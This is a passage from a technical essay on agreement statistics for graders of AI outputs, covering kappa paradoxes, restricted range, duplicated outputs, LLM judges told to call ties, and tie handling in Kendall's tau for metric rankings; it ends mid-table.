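In the worst case, the percentage of matches is high but there is no agreement at all on the rare grade. This happened in a check for *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026), which measures how far a model's stated beliefs follow the user's. A model that changes its stated belief because of good new evidence isn't being sycophantic, so the study uses LLM judges to flag prompts that contain such evidence and leaves those prompts out.

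The study compared the judges' flags with human ratings on 77 prompts, and the two matched on 92% of them. But the judges flagged one prompt and the human raters flagged five others. Kappa for those counts is −0.02, while AC1 is 0.92, the same as for Ruth and Omar's second batch.

Botas and colleagues rightly call the check uninformative. The raters said the task confused them, and the prompts were written to avoid new evidence, so there was little to find. The two LLM judges in this screen flagged only 0.6% and 1.5% of the prompts. They agreed on 98.4% of prompts, with a kappa of 0.28. The paper attributes the modest kappa to high chance agreement, but only about a quarter of the judges' flags matched. The study partly guards against this by dropping any prompt that either judge flags.

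Kappa can even be clearly negative when most grades match. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) studied software that extracts legal reasoning from court decisions. Its raters gave the same grade for the form of a summary 78.6% of the time and were never more than one grade apart. Yet both linear- and quadratic-weighted kappa were −0.11, which the paper calls a textbook case of the paradox. The raters probably each lowered the grade of at least one summary, but never the same one. For instance, 11 matches and three such disagreements among 14 summaries would produce these figures. The raters may still have been right that most summaries were well formed.

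In *AStockArena* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents that make investment decisions, two sets of annotations matched on 94.43% of 1,293 items. Kappa was 0.49 with all four labels kept separate. With the slightly coarser categories that the study used in its audit, kappa was 0.48 and AC1 was 0.94.

All 72 disagreements were between "coherent" and "partially coherent". Annotation A used "partially coherent" 15 times and annotation B used it 77 times, with 10 items in common, so agreement on that label was 0.22. The published figures imply that the annotations agreed on all 27 items that got one of the two remaining labels. The kappa of 0.49 therefore combines perfect agreement on those 27 items with poor agreement on "partially coherent". *AStockArena* mentions both the skew and the different use of "partially coherent", which is more useful than attributing the kappa to the skew alone.

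### Too few cases to judge

A low coefficient can also mean that the sample has too few examples of the rare grade. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested whether LLM judges give the same verdict when a question and answer are translated. Each judge saw 300 question-and-answer pairs in six languages. When judging whether the answer was a refusal, Command-A had 99.89% agreement across languages but a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.00, while Gemini had 99.88% agreement and an alpha of 0.86.

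Command-A's figures are consistent with a single "yes" among 1,800 verdicts. If one answer gets a "yes" in one language and a "no" in the other five, 5 of its 15 language pairs disagree, which is 0.11% of the pairs across all 300 answers. Without that "yes", alpha would have been undefined, as it was for GPT-4o-mini, which had 100% agreement.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues say that in such cases high raw agreement reflects how common a label is rather than how reliable the judge is. They count a judge as reliable only if both figures are high. This rule is sensible for accepting a judge, but it doesn't justify calling Command-A unreliable at spotting refusals, because it had almost none to spot. Gemini's alpha is stronger evidence, since Gemini must have found some refusals and judged them consistently.

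A comparison within one human study supports the same point. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three experts check 200 responses to politically sensitive prompts.

| Question | Share of "yes" labels | Observed agreement | AC1 | Mean Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model refuse? | 5.2% | 97.3% | 0.97 | 0.72 |
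| Did it answer in the language of the prompt? | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Did it promote the official narrative? | 31.3% | 65.0% | 0.39 | 0.32 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the low kappa for language to skew and use AC1 as their main coefficient. But skew doesn't always produce a low kappa. Only about one label in 20 was a refusal, yet kappa for refusals was 0.72 because the experts mostly identified the same ones. For language, judging by the percentages, only about four of the 600 labels were "no". That is too few to show much about whether the experts could identify a change of language, although the task is easy enough that they probably could.

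In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two raters scored models used to analyse maps and satellite images. They matched on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, and the paper lists a kappa of 0.00 for both. Kappa is actually undefined in the second case, because both raters must have given every model the same score. The paper correctly notes that AC1 reflects the high agreement, but the count of 13 of 14 already shows it. On another dimension, where all disagreements were by one level, quadratic-weighted kappa and AC2 were both 0.912.

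### Opposite choices for the same reason

Mohtadi and Demartini (2026), in *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis*, compared human and LLM judgements of whether search results were relevant. Only 27% of results in one dataset and 15% in the other were relevant. Mohtadi and Demartini chose AC1 over kappa on the grounds that kappa drops sharply when labels are imbalanced. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, tested LLM judges on chatbot replies to users with symptoms of psychosis. They expected mostly negative labels and chose kappa on the grounds that it is robust to imbalance.

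"Robust" means different things in the two papers. AC1 stays high when the labels bunch together, while kappa stays low when a rater gets matches just by repeating the common label. The rejected alternatives also differ. Reese and colleagues preferred kappa to the F1 score, a measure of how well one set of labels recovers another. For a yes/no label, the F1 score for "yes" is calculated the same way as agreement on "yes". If "yes" is rare, this score will be close to kappa, so choosing between kappa and F1 probably mattered less than choosing between kappa and AC1.

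Mohtadi and Demartini used AC1 to find groups of similar search results on which people and LLMs disagreed. In a group where nearly everything is irrelevant, an LLM that misses the few relevant results can still have a high AC1. The method is therefore better at finding groups with many disagreements than at finding groups where the LLM fails on rare but important results.

*RupeeBias* reports PABAK instead of kappa because its validators accepted nearly all the translations into Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, which the paper says makes kappa uninformative. It describes the PABAK values as "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. But Landis and Koch designed that scale for kappa, and a validator who approved every translation without reading it would probably also get a high PABAK. Following Byrt, Bishop and Carlin's advice to report kappa with additional information would have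 been more useful to readers.

*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) compared failures by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The models failed at the same stage in 95.1% of 7,763 cases, but about 96% of each company's failures were at the first stage, so chance alone would produce 93.0% agreement. The paper calls the kappa of 0.29 more honest than the raw percentage. It bases its main conclusion on how agreement varied between better- and lesser-known products, which is a good way to avoid relying on one coefficient.

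### r-wg, an index that ignores the spread between outputs

Another index, r-wg, comes from organisational psychology. Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a version of it to vouch for the human grades behind a new set of metrics. Two annotators graded each of 8,617 outputs from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The version they used compares the variance of an output's grades with the largest variance possible:

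r-wg = 1 − variance between raters / largest possible variance

For two raters, r-wg is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between their grades to the squared length of the scale. Ruth and Omar's scale runs from 0 to 2, so their r-wg is 1 − 0.08 / 4 = 0.98 for both batches. If they had kept the same mix of grades but assigned them without reading the outputs, it would have been 0.67 for the first batch and 0.96 for the second. The formula does not include how much the outputs differ from each other, so when most outputs get the same grade, raters can score highly without distinguishing between them.

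Alam and colleagues report an r-wg of 0.84 and conclude that the grades are reliable. The average grade was 4.33, so most grades were near the top. Suppose 60% of grades were 5s, 20% were 4s, 15% were 3s and 5% were 2s, which gives almost the same average. Two annotators who graded at random in those proportions would have an r-wg of 0.90 if the variance is divided by the number of raters, or 0.79 if it is divided by one less, as is common for small samples. The reported 0.84 lies between these values and corresponds to a typical gap between the annotators of 1.6 grades with the first method and 1.1 with the second.

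The real distribution may be different, and the annotators may well have distinguished good outputs from bad, but r-wg can't show that they did. It was lowest for paraphrases (0.73), which also had the lowest average grade (3.84), and highest for headlines (0.89), which averaged 4.41. Across the six sources of outputs, r-wg and the average grade correlate at 0.87. Alam and colleagues attribute the low figure for paraphrases to the subjectivity of the task. That may be part of the reason, but grades less concentrated at the top would also lower r-wg. An intraclass correlation or Krippendorff's alpha for the same grades would help settle the question.

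### What to report

The most useful thing to publish is the full table of grades, with one rater's grades in the rows and the other's in the columns. It takes up little space, and readers can calculate any agreement coefficient from it. With more than two raters, a table for each pair serves the same purpose.

Studies should next report agreement on each grade and the number of outputs behind it, followed by two coefficients that define chance agreement differently, such as kappa and AC1. If the two are close, the choice between them hardly matters. Rowe and colleagues also checked a filter on 100 posts, half of which the model had labelled as describing harm from AI, and found a kappa of 0.78 and an AC1 of 0.82. If the coefficients are far apart, as they are for the same study's summaries, readers should look at the rare grades before trusting either.

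Balancing the sample provides more examples of the rare grade but also tends to raise kappa. Researchers should therefore report how they chose the sample, and should not present the result as the kappa for outputs in their natural proportions.

Every figure also needs an interval. For Ruth and Omar's second batch, the report could look like this:

| Figure | Value | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
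| Observed agreement | 0.92 | 0.85 to 0.96 |
| Agreement on grade 2 | 0.96 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| Agreement on grade 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 to 0.61 |
| Agreement on grade 0 | 1.00 | 0.34 to 1.00 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.30 | −0.17 to 0.76 |
| AC1 | 0.92 | 0.86 to 0.97 |

The intervals for kappa and AC1 use the rough standard error from the previous section, which ignores uncertainty in the chance agreement. Repeatedly resampling the outputs would give better intervals. The intervals for single grades use Wilson's method on the outputs that at least one rater gave that grade. For grade 1, there are only nine such outputs.

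Kappa's interval runs from below zero to "substantial", so 100 outputs are far too few to show how well Ruth and Omar can identify a partly right answer. AC1's interval is narrow because AC1 mostly reflects their agreement on the 2s. They agreed on only one partly right answer in the 100 outputs. At that rate, they would have to grade about 5,000 outputs if they need to agree on about 50 partly right answers before anyone relies on that grade.

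## Why near-identical outputs make grades unreliable

Most of the outputs in Ruth and Omar's second batch deserved the same grade, which left few real differences for them to agree about. The same problem can arise when every system answers in almost the words of the reference, because nearly every output then deserves the top grade. It can also arise when two systems give nearly the same answer, right or wrong, because raters then have to rely on trivial differences or call a tie. Repeated outputs have the opposite effect. If a sample contains the same output many times, the figures look better than they are, because 100 grades may describe only 20 texts.

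### Outputs that are close to the reference

In the true-score model, reliability depends on the outputs as well as the rater. In the table, the rater's error variance stays at 0.25 while the outputs become more alike.

| Variance of true grades | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The rater is equally precise in every row, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. Two grades must therefore differ by √2 × 1.96 × 0.5 = 1.39 points before error alone becomes an unlikely explanation, a threshold Matheson calls the smallest detectable difference. If true grades are normally distributed, about a third of pairs of outputs have true grades at least that far apart when the variance is 1.0, but only about one pair in 500 does when the variance is 0.10.

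Psychologists call this narrowing of the sample "restriction of range." *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* reports a lower intraclass correlation for health states with more cognitive impairment. The paper calls this an artefact and attributes it to less varied scores, not to poorer agreement. Even so, the scores are less reliable for telling those health states apart.

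Zhang (2026), in *Evaluating AI chatbots for providing health advice on occupational sedentary behavior*, shows how a varied sample can make grades look more reliable. Nine experts rated 60 answers on a scale from 1 to 6, 20 each from a specialised chatbot, a general chatbot and standard educational materials. The single-rater intraclass correlation for the overall score was 0.93 across all 60 answers, but lower within each source. Zhang warns against reading the 0.93 as strong agreement on individual answers.

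The published averages support that warning. The three sources averaged 5.06, 4.47 and 4.15, and the ratings within each source had standard deviations of only 0.11 to 0.16. If the experts had told the sources apart but scored at random within each one, with the same spread, their scores would still have correlated at about 0.89. The general chatbot's average and standard deviation for usefulness match those of 179 fives and one six.

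How the range of grades narrows also affects reliability. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* describes simulations in which reliability fell most under direct restriction, where selection uses the ratings themselves. A researcher who calculates agreement only on outputs that one rater graded highly should expect a particularly low figure.

A low coefficient can have causes besides restricted range. In *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*, two AI raters scored four models, and the intraclass correlation for each model was between −0.149 and 0.048. The paper attributes the negative values to both raters scoring M1 and M2 near the top of the scale. But M2 had the highest correlation, and M4, which the paper does not list among the models near the top, had the lowest.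 The raters also seem to have interpreted the criteria differently.

Comparing error variances helps to show whether two samples differ in reliability because of their outputs or their raters. For two equally lenient raters, the error variance is half the average squared difference between their grades. If it is the same in both samples, the difference in reliability comes from the outputs. If it is larger in one sample, the raters did worse on that sample.

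Matheson uses the same idea to predict reliability in a new sample:

reliability in new sample = 1 − error variance / total variance in new sample

Suppose a pilot study finds a reliability of 0.80 and a total variance of 1.25. The error variance is then 0.25. If the grades in the main study have a total variance of only 0.35, the predicted reliability is 1 − 0.25 / 0.35 = 0.29.

The prediction assumes that raters make errors of the same size in both samples, but their errors may be larger when the new outputs are better. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), pairs of annotators who scored answers in Korean agreed most often on the lowest score and less often as scores rose. People may find it easier to recognise a bad answer than to decide how good a good one is.

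### Outputs that are close to each other

Two systems can be hard to compare even when their outputs vary a lot from question to question. Suppose both systems do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones. Each system's true grades have a variance of 1.0 and the rater's error variance is 0.25, so the reliability of a single grade is 0.80. But a comparison depends on the difference between the two outputs for the same question. If the systems' true grades correlate at r, then:

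variance of true differences = 2 × 1.0 × (1 − r)

error variance of differences = 2 × 0.25

Suppose each system's grades have a true-quality variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.25, which gives a reliability of 0.80. If the true quality of the two systems' outputs correlates at r = 0.9, the difference between their grades has a true variance of 0.2 and an error variance of 0.5, so its reliability is 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.29. A study could therefore correctly report a reliability of 0.80 even though its grades barely distinguish the two systems on any one question. This calculation assumes that the errors in the two grades are unrelated. If the same rater grades both outputs and misreads the question the same way each time, part of the error cancels.

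The same model shows how agreement changes as the gap narrows. The table assumes normally distributed errors and grades fine enough to avoid ties.

| True gap between two outputs | Chance that one rater orders them correctly | Chance that two raters agree on the order |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 92% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 56% | 51% |

Real raters also agree less when outputs are close in quality. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five experts rank AI-written reports that answered research questions. Each comparison covered three reports from a pool of six systems, and two experts judged each comparison. The two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of the 600 pairs, with a disagreement counted whenever one expert called a tie and the other stated a preference. When Hwang and colleagues limited the analysis to one strong, one middling and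 one weak system, agreement was substantially higher, both among the experts and between the experts and the LLM judge.

They also report that agreement rises to 82.9% with half credit for pairs where one grader chose a tie and the other a preference. That can't be right, because half credit for every disagreement would raise it only to 77.5%. Full credit for those pairs would produce 82.9% if they made up 28% of all pairs and another 17% had opposite preferences. In that case, most of the disagreements were over whether the reports differed at all.

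Researchers sometimes remove close pairs before grading. *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation* (2024), which tests a measure of how much of a text comes from its human author, kept only pairs whose scores on that measure differed by more than 0.1. All three annotators agreed on 91.47% of the 1,500 pairs. Most of the mismatches between the measure and the annotators involved pairs with smaller gaps, so the annotators would probably agree less, both with each other and with the measure, on the pairs left out.

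Researchers disagree about how similar different systems' outputs are in general. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argues that language models give much the same responses even to open-ended prompts. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the earlier paper compared these responses with ones to unrelated prompts, so much of the similarity comes from answering the same prompt. They leave open whether the effect is real. The dispute matters less for questions with a reference answer, since good systems should converge on that answer.

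### Outputs that appear many times

Suppose Ruth and Omar grade 20 different outputs and agree on 14. The table shows what happens when some outputs appear more than once and the researcher counts every copy as a separate item, assuming each rater gives all copies of an output the same grade.

| Sample | Matching grades | Agreement | Apparent 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 different outputs | 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
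| Each output five times | 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% |
| Five outputs they agree on 17 times each, the rest once | 94 of 100 | 94% | 88% to 97% |

Copying every output equally leaves agreement unchanged but makes the interval around it less than half as wide. Copying only easy outputs also raises agreement. Sampling each system many times can easily have this effect, because short factual answers tend to come out the same every time and are the easiest to grade.

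The usual correction is the design effect. If the outputs fall into groups of m, and scores within a group correlate at ρ, then:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = number of outputs / design effect

For agreement, the score is 1 if the raters match on an output and 0 if they don't. With five exact copies of each output, ρ is 1 and the design effect is 5, so the 100 items count as 20 independent ones. The standard error of the 70% is then 10 percentage points instead of 4.6. Groups of five near-copies with a correlation of 0.5 have a design effect of 3, so 100 items count as 33. Weak correlations also matter when groups are large. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample is 29% of the actual number of items.

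Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that doesn't require equal groups:

clustered standard error = √(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄))

SE is the ordinary standard error, s̄ is the average score, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different items in the same group. If scores within a group are unrelated, the sum is close to zero. If the items are exact copies, each group counts as one observation. On MGSM, a test of 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, the clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one. The square of this ratio is the design effect, 3.5, so the 2,500 scores gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one.

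Another method is to resample whole groups instead of single items, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does. Both methods need a reasonable number of groups. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that intervals based on clustered standard errors were unreliable in small samples, and that only a Bayesian model of the groups had the right coverage at every sample size tested. Twenty groups are probably too few to trust Miller's formula.

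Grouping corrects the width of an interval but not its centre. In the last row of the table, five texts make up 85% of the sample, so it is equivalent to only about seven independent outputs. Grouping would widen the interval to reflect this but leave the estimate at 94%. Removing the extra copies brings the estimate back to 70%.

Removing copies isn't always right, though. If users receive those five answers 85% of the time, 94% is the better estimate of how often the raters would agree on what users see. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives a related example from Anthropic's report on its model Claude 2. On four of 328 test prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That shows how many prompts caused trouble, but not how often users would receive such a response.

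### Small edits with large consequences

Outputs with similar wording may differ greatly in quality. Changing a dose from 5 mg to 50 mg, for example, adds only one character. Or suppose the reference is "Do not take ibuprofen with this drug". One output drops the "not", and another reads "Avoid ibuprofen while you are on this medicine". A word-overlap score divides twice the number of shared words by the total number of words in both texts. The dangerous output scores 12 / 13 = 0.92, and the correct one scores 4 / 15 = 0.27.

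Such errors occur in practice. In *Can the Administrative Loads of Physicians be Alleviated by AI-Facilitated Clinical Documentation?*, a doctor reported that an AI note-taking tool often recorded that patients had done something when they had said "I did not." Metrics more sophisticated than word overlap have also had trouble with negation. *DEMETR* (2022) measured how sensitive translation metrics were to planted errors. One metric, COMET-QE, was about three to four times as sensitive to repeated words as to a negated sentence.

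Near-identical outputs may deserve very different grades, for example when one of them drops a "not". Raters may overlook such a small difference, and two raters who both miss it will agree perfectly even though their grade is wrong.

*Explaining with Contrastive Phrasal Highlighting* (Briakou, Goyal and Carpuat, 2023) tested whether people notice small changes that reverse a text's meaning. Bilingual crowd workers compared 50 Portuguese texts with English translations and looked for serious errors. Ten translations had one or two words changed to flip the meaning, such as "harms" for "benefits". Another ten had other planted errors, many of them added phrases. When workers missed an added phrase, they had usually seen it but called it minor. Workers often overlooked the flipped meanings entirely. Graders who compare an output with a reference in the same language may do better, since that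 is probably easier than comparing texts in two languages.

People also miss errors that nobody planted. In *Sensitivity of BLANC to human-scored qualities of text summaries* (2020), several annotators looked for factual errors in 300 summaries. After discussion, they agreed on 65 errors, but on average only slightly more than one annotator had marked each error beforehand. For some kinds of error, *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021) recommends treating each annotator as precise but likely to miss errors, and combining what they find.

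A majority vote can miss more dropped "nots" than a single rater does. Suppose each of three raters independently notices 40% of them. At least two raters will notice 35%, and at least one will notice 78%. A researcher could therefore send every output that any rater flags for a second look, which would also deal with false alarms.

### What LLM judges lose when told to call ties

If two outputs really are equivalent, a tie is the correct verdict. LLM judges tend to favour answers with citations even when the citations add nothing, so researchers often tell them to ignore such features, which pushes them towards ties. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested whether judges that follow this instruction also ignore real differences.

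They first made 400 pairs of equivalent answers to questions from HotpotQA, which requires readers to combine facts, and FinQA, which covers financial data. One answer in each pair was plain, and the other added source titles, citation markers and similar material to the same content. Nobody checked the pairs by hand, since they were equivalent by design.

Zhao and colleagues also collected 1,000 HotpotQA pairs with naturally differing sources and wording, and two graduate students checked 200 of them without knowing the expected label. Both students called 183 pairs equivalent, and they agreed on only one other. This supports the claim that most pairs were equivalent, but it is little evidence of whether the students could spot a pair that wasn't.

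The same students judged 200 pairs in which both answers were correct but the plain one was better. In 100 "soft" pairs, the plain answer was slightly more specific, but both students preferred it in only one pair. In 100 "moderate" pairs, the cited answer left out a step in the supporting evidence. Both students preferred the plain answer in 91 of these and called the other nine ties.

Five LLM judges then compared the moderate pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that favoured the plain answer. Nearly all the others were ties.

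| Judge | No warning | Ignore citation format | Correctness first, then support | Tie if both are correct | Two-step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 2.0 | 99.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 71.5 | 11.0 | 100.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5 | 82.5 | 79.0 | 15.0 | 97.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 25.5 | 98.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100.0 | 97.0 | 43.0 | 52.0 | 96.5 |

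The strictest instruction worked well on the equivalent pairs. Without a warning, GPT-5.5 chose the cited copy in 85.8% of the HotpotQA comparisons, and with the strictest instruction it always called a tie. But that instruction also required judges to call a tie if two correct answers differed only in the detail of their support, which is how the moderate pairs differed. The sharp drop in the fourth column therefore mostly reflects judges following the instruction, as Zhao and colleagues recognise when they call it a stress test.

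The third column is better evidence because its instruction let judges break ties by how complete the support was. Claude still called a tie on 42 of the 100 pairs. The students had called nine ties, and Claude matched five of them, while placing 42 ties at random would have matched about four. GPT-5.5 lost almost nothing under the same instruction, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the judge.

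The three commercial judges chose the right answer at least 93% of the time when the other answer was plainly wrong, so tests with obvious errors would not have revealed the problem.

In the two-step method, the judge first rewrites each answer as a list of facts, reasoning links and missing support, without the citations, and then compares the lists. Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a recovery, but if the students are the standard, the method also loses nearly all of the genuine ties, because the right figure is 91%, not 100%. They acknowledge that the first step may do part of the grading, since it already records what is missing. The method costs more than five times as much as a single comparison.

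The study did not give human raters the stricter instructions. Raters told to "ignore small differences" could well miss real ones too, but how many they would miss is unknown.

### Ways to make the grades more informative

The simplest remedy is to sample outputs across a wider range of quality. Suppose a researcher adds an equal number of weak outputs to a set of good ones. Within each group, the true variance is 0.10, but the group averages are two points apart. The variance of the whole sample is then 1.10, and reliability rises from 0.29 to 0.81. This shows that raters can tell weak outputs from good ones, but not that they can rank two good systems, because reliability among the good outputs is still 0.29. If normal use involves mostly good outputs, the researcher should also report the reliability among good outputs, and weight each group by how common it is in normal use when estimating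 average quality or agreement.

Adding deliberately damaged outputs tests whether raters notice a known error. The researcher must first check that each inserted error is valid, because a rater who correctly ignores an invalid one would be counted as missing an error. In *FLAWS* (2025), two language models inserted errors into 59 scientific papers, and people judged 90% of one model's insertions and 97% of the other's to be valid errors.

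Planted errors should also resemble the errors that systems make. *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation* (2021) found that translation tests pinpointed errors better when they used machine-generated references instead of human-written ones, which suggests that researchers should plant errors in real outputs rather than in the reference. Raters who catch 80% of planted errors still may not catch 80% of natural ones. Researchers must also exclude the outputs with planted errors from the systems' average grades.

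Researchers can also ask raters directly whether two outputs are equivalent, as Bulian and colleagues did with outputs and references. Raters then don't have to invent a preference, and their answers apply to normal use if users only need one text to be able to replace the other. Researchers need a follow-up question to learn how much worse a non-equivalent output is. If nearly every pair is equivalent, the answers will be heavily skewed and agreement figures will be hard to interpret.

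Marking the differences makes small edits easier to see. In an error-detection experiment by Briakou and colleagues, workers who saw highlights from a program that looks for differences in meaning caught significantly more of the flipped meanings than workers who didn't. In a separate experiment on subtler differences, highlights raised agreement between workers (kappa) from 0.51 to 0.66 for English and French and from 0.33 to 0.52 for English and Spanish. But some workers found many false alarms, and others worried about missing errors that weren't highlighted.

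Highlights may also raise agreement because everyone looks at the same words. *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2024) reports much higher agreement when an AI system marked possible errors in advance, and suggests that the marks probably primed all the annotators in the same way. A plain word-by-word comparison would at least mark every dropped "not", but it would mark nearly everything in a free paraphrase.

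Marks also change what the grades measure, because they help raters find faults that most users would have to find on their own. This helps when the aim is to measure correctness, but not when the aim is to predict what users will notice. A researcher can measure the effect by giving the marks to only half of the raters and planting a few errors that the marks miss.

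## How tied human grades change the ranking of metrics

Raters who can't tell two outputs apart usually give both the same grade. Many metrics almost never give two outputs the same score, because their scores have many decimal places. A researcher validating such a metric has to decide whether to count a small score difference as a mistake when raters graded the two outputs equally. That decision can change which metric ranks first.

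### Counting pairs

A common way to rank metrics is to take pairs of outputs and check whether each metric orders them as the raters did. Every pair falls into one of five groups.

| Count | Raters | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| C | Prefer one output | Prefers the same one |
| D | Prefer one output | Prefers the other one |
| H | Tie | Prefers one output |
| M | Prefer one output | Ties |
| B | Tie | Ties |

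Without ties, Kendall's tau is (C − D) / (C + D), which is 1 if the metric orders every pair correctly and −1 if it orders every pair backwards.

Human grades tie more often when the scale is coarse or the system is good. Ruth used three grades about equally often in her first batch, and 33% of all pairs of outputs tie. She gave 94 of the 100 outputs from the better system a 2, and 89% of the pairs in that batch tie.

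Real data can also contain many ties. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) analysed data from the 2022 edition of the yearly translation metrics contest at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). Expert translators marked the errors in each translation, and its score depended on the number and severity of those errors. For English to German, 53% of pairs of translations of the same text tied, compared with 44% for English to Russian and 42% for Chinese to English. Three quarters of the English-to-German ties were between two translations with no errors.

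The metrics in that contest differed widely in how often they produced ties. On English to German, Metric-X, which predicts a decimal score, gave tied scores to 0.7% of pairs, while GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 for a score, did so for 69.6%.

### One wrong pair against six

Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the problem using six outputs that raters graded 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. Metric 1 scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, and Metric 2 scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

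Six outputs make 15 pairs, and the raters tie six of those pairs. Metric 1 ties the same six and orders eight of the other nine correctly. Its only mistake is swapping the two best outputs. Metric 2 orders all nine correctly but scores one output higher than the other in each of the six tied pairs.

Statisticians and the WMT organisers have adapted Kendall's tau to handle ties in several ways. In the table, n is the number of outputs, and k is the number of distinct grades or distinct scores, whichever is smaller.

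| Statistic | Formula | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau-a | (C − D) / all pairs | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Tau-b | (C − D) / √((C + D + H)(C + D + M)) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Tau-c | 2(C − D) / (n²(k − 1) / k) | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| WMT 2010 version | (C − D − M) / (C + D + M) | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| WMT 2013 version | (C − D) / (C + D) | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| WMT 2014 version | (C − D) / (C + D + M) | 0.78 | 1.00 |
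| Accuracy with ties | (C + B) / all pairs | 0.93 | 0.60 |

(Deutsch and colleagues leave out the factor of 2 in tau-c, so they print half these values.)

No version of tau credits a metric for B, the pairs tied by both the metric and the raters. The three WMT versions also ignore H, the pairs tied by the raters but not by the metric, so they give Metric 2 a perfect score even though it has six such pairs. Tau-b penalises these pairs, but only enough to make the two metrics' scores almost equal.

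Deutsch and colleagues propose accuracy with ties, the share of pairs for which the metric and the raters give the same result. Metric 1 matches the raters on 14 of 15 pairs and Metric 2 on 9. This measure is observed agreement with three possible grades, "first is better", "second is better" and "tie", so it has the same weakness as observed agreement when one grade dominates.

### How a metric can gain by avoiding hard questions

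Outputs that answer different questions are hard to compare, so researchers often calculate tau separately for each question and average the results. Tau-b is undefined for a question if the metric gives every answer the same score, because C, D and H are then all zero and the formula gives 0/0. It is also undefined if the raters give every answer the same grade. In practice, researchers drop such questions from the average.

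Suppose a metric has a tau-b of 0.5 on 50 easy questions and 0.1 on 50 hard ones, for an average of 0.3. If it gave all the answers to each hard question the same score, those questions would drop out of the average, which would rise to 0.5 even though the metric's scores would carry less information about the outputs.

Deutsch and colleagues showed that this works on real data. They sorted Metric-X's scores into a few equal-width bands, so that translations with similar scores tied. Metric-X's average tau-b rose by a large margin, while the average covered fewer texts.

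Averaging over different sets of texts affected the 2022 comparison, even if nobody intended it. MaTESe, which ties 71.9% of English–German pairs, had an average tau-b of 0.281 over 773 texts, while Metric-X had 0.270 over 1,133. On the 773 texts they shared, Metric-X was ahead, with 0.296.

Counting undefined values as 0 would keep hard questions from being left out of a metric's score, but it would also penalise a metric for tying outputs that the raters tied too. Accuracy with ties is always defined, so the score includes every question.

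### Tie calibration

Under accuracy with ties, a metric that never gives tied scores gets every human tie wrong. Deutsch and colleagues therefore treat small differences in a metric's scores as ties, and they set the cutoff with a procedure called tie calibration.

The procedure first calculates the difference between the metric's scores for each pair of outputs. It then tries each difference as a threshold, counting pairs as tied if their scores differ by no more than that amount, and recalculates the accuracy each time. It keeps the threshold with the highest accuracy.

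For Metric 2, the candidates are the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The table also includes 0, which leaves its scores unchanged.

| Threshold | Pairs the metric ties | Human ties matched (of 6) | Other pairs ordered correctly (of 9) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 7 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 14 | 6 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 15 | 6 | 0 | 0.40 |

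Calibration raises Metric 2 from 0.60 to 0.67. Metric 1 stays at 0.93, because any threshold above 0 would turn correct preferences into ties.

The choice of statistic changed the 2022 ranking for English to German considerably. Ranks among the 18 metrics are in brackets.

| Metric | Pairs tied | Tau-b | WMT 2010 version | Calibrated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
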